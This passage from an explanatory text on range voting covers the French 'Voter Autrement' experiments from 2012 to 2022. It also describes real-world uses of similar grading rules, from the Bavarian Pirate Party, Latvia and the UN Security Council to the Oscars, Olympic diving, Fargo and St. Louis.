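Longer scales had practical drawbacks, however. In Strasbourg, 8.9% of participants contradicted themselves by grading a candidate they had not approved above one they had. The figure was below 4% on both three-grade scales. In Strasbourg, 6.5% of range ballots were blank or spoiled, compared with 3.4% in Saint-Étienne and 1.2% in Louvigny.

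Voters did not use most of the extra precision either. Two thirds of all grades in Strasbourg were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, and Baujard and colleagues suggest that nine grades would suit most voters better than 21. Hillinger's three grades would have lost little information about the electorate as a whole, but more about each voter's opinion. Almost a third of the consistent ballots with three grades gave the same grade to some approved and unapproved candidates, compared with only 9% on the longer scale.

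### Ballots without consequences

These experiments did not affect who won office. The participants had no polls showing who was ahead under range voting, and no party told them how to grade. Baujard and colleagues expect more strategic grading if a country adopts the rule, because parties and the media would discuss it.

Parties might also choose different candidates and programmes under a different rule. The 2012 experiment took both as given, so its results can be used to compare ways of counting the same electorate's opinions, but not to predict who would have become president. They show that ordinary voters can fill in a range ballot, and the random assignment in 2017 shows that the labels affect how voters fill it in.

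There is some reason to expect voters to grade sincerely even when the result counts. In a large election, a single voter is almost as unlikely to change the result as a participant in an experiment. Baujard and Lebon, in *Not-so-strategic voters*, find that fewer than 7% of official votes in the 2017 presidential election were insincere strategic votes. When voters had to choose between expressing an opinion and voting strategically to influence the result, they were twice as likely to express the opinion.

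Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009), in *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, propose that some people get satisfaction from voting for what they think is right, and that this satisfaction matters more, and material self-interest less, as the chance of deciding the result falls. Their laboratory experiment produced evidence consistent with this theory.

Both studies support range voting only indirectly, because the French voters had to choose one candidate and Feddersen and colleagues did not study grades. A voter who wants to express moral approval might give a top grade to every acceptable candidate, which would look like strategic voting.

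### Later experiments

The tests grew after 2012. In 2017, 6,358 people took part at polling stations and 37,739 online, according to *Voter Autrement 2017 for the French Presidential Election*. Researchers have run similar experiments with approval voting in Germany and Benin.

*Voter Autrement 2022, Protocole In Situ Strasbourg* (Igersheim, 2022) reports a test of range voting at two polling stations, with a scale from −1 to 4 and blanks counted as −1. Mélenchon, who had also won the official vote at these stations, came first with 853 points from 443 usable ballots. The Green candidate, Yannick Jadot, rose from fourth place in the official vote to second, with 534 points. Le Pen fell from third to tenth and received a −1 on 77% of the ballots. The electorate at these stations was unusually left-wing, and Mélenchon's official share there was almost twice his national share.

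An online survey in the same year dealt better with the problem of volunteers. Lebon, Baujard and colleagues, in *Dataset Description*, recruited 1,972 people to represent the French population, and 1,002 of them graded the candidates from −1 to 4. The survey also asked for each person's sincere opinion of the candidates on a scale from 0 to 20, so researchers can check whether people voted differently from how they felt, rather than infer it as they had to in the polling-station experiments.

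Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2024), in *Élection présidentielle 2022*, conclude that Macron would have won under approval voting, range voting and majority judgment, as he did under the official system. The order of the other candidates also stayed fairly stable under two of the three alternative rules. These results differ from those of earlier experiments, and Baujard and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in how French voters see the candidates. How much range voting changes a ranking thus depends on who is running and how divisive they are.

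### Uses outside experiments

Real elections can show whether a proof's assumptions hold and how often range voting breaks a condition such as electing the Condorcet winner. Researchers need individual ballots for this, because totals don't show how the same person graded two candidates. Existing uses of range voting also differ from its definition in ways that affect which axioms hold.

The Pirate Party in Bavaria has used a method close to range voting. Its members graded would-be candidates from 0 to 10, and the party ranked them by average to draw up an election list, leaving out anyone with an average below 5. In the running example, B would head the list, A would come second with 5.10, and C would be left off.

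The minimum average makes the general level of the grades matter, which it doesn't under plain range voting. If two of A's supporters gave A 4 and B 2 instead of 10 and 8, B's lead would still be 388 points, but A's average would drop to 4.98 and A would lose the place on the list. Ranking by averages can also let one large group fill every place near the top, which isn't a problem when there is only one winner.

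Latvia uses three grades in parliamentary elections. As Baujard and colleagues describe it, voters choose a party list and can then mark a candidate on it with a plus, cross out the name or leave it unmarked. A plus adds one vote to the candidate's total, and crossing out the name subtracts one. Among the voters for one list, this is range voting with the grades 1, 0 and −1, except that several candidates can win.

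The Latvian system shows that a country can run such a count when seats depend on it. It also applies the compensation axiom, since a plus and a crossing-out cancel. But the official formula makes them cancel, so the results can't show whether voters regard the two marks as equally strong. Researchers with access to individual ballots could at least study how voters use the three grades when the result matters.

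The UN Security Council holds straw polls when it chooses a Secretary-General. Each member marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In the last poll of 2016, António Guterres received 13 "encourage" marks, no "discourage" marks and two "no opinion" marks. The ballot resembles range voting with three grades, but no formula determines the winner from the marks. The poll only prepares for a formal vote, in which any of the five permanent members can use a veto. A "discourage" mark from one of them can therefore outweigh all the other marks, which violates anonymity.

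The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences has used *reweighted range voting* to nominate films for its visual effects award. The film with the highest total takes the first place. Each ballot then loses weight according to how highly it graded the films already chosen, so that one group of voters can't decide every nomination. If those earlier grades add up to *s* and the top grade is *M*, the ballot's new weight is

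1 / (1 + *s*/*M*)

In the running example, B takes the first place. The 51 ballots that gave B 8 are then weighted by 1/1.8, and the 49 that gave B 10 by 1/2. A takes the second place with about 283 points to C's 122.5. The result between A and C now depends on the grades for B, so the rule no longer satisfies independence of irrelevant candidates from the second place onwards.

Judged sports also add up marks, but many discard the extremes first. In Olympic diving with seven judges, scorers discard the two highest and two lowest marks, then multiply the sum of the other three by the difficulty of the dive. Such a *trimmed mean* is a compromise between the mean used in range voting and the median used in majority judgment. With three judges, dropping the highest and lowest marks would leave the median. Because trimming makes a judge's influence depend on the other judges' marks, results from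 sport are poor evidence about separability or participation under the plain mean. The use of trimming does show that organisers who average grades worry about exaggeration.

Fargo, North Dakota, is the clearest political example of the two-grade case, approval voting. Its voters adopted the method in 2018, and the city first used it in 2020. The rule for electing the mayor matched the definition exactly, but city commission elections filled two seats at once. St. Louis has used approval voting since 2021, but only in a primary that sends two candidates to a runoff.

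These elections show that voters and officials can manage approval ballots, but they provide no evidence about middle grades or about minorities with strong preferences outweighing majorities. Fargo's experience was also short, because North Dakota banned approval and ranked-choice voting in April 2025.
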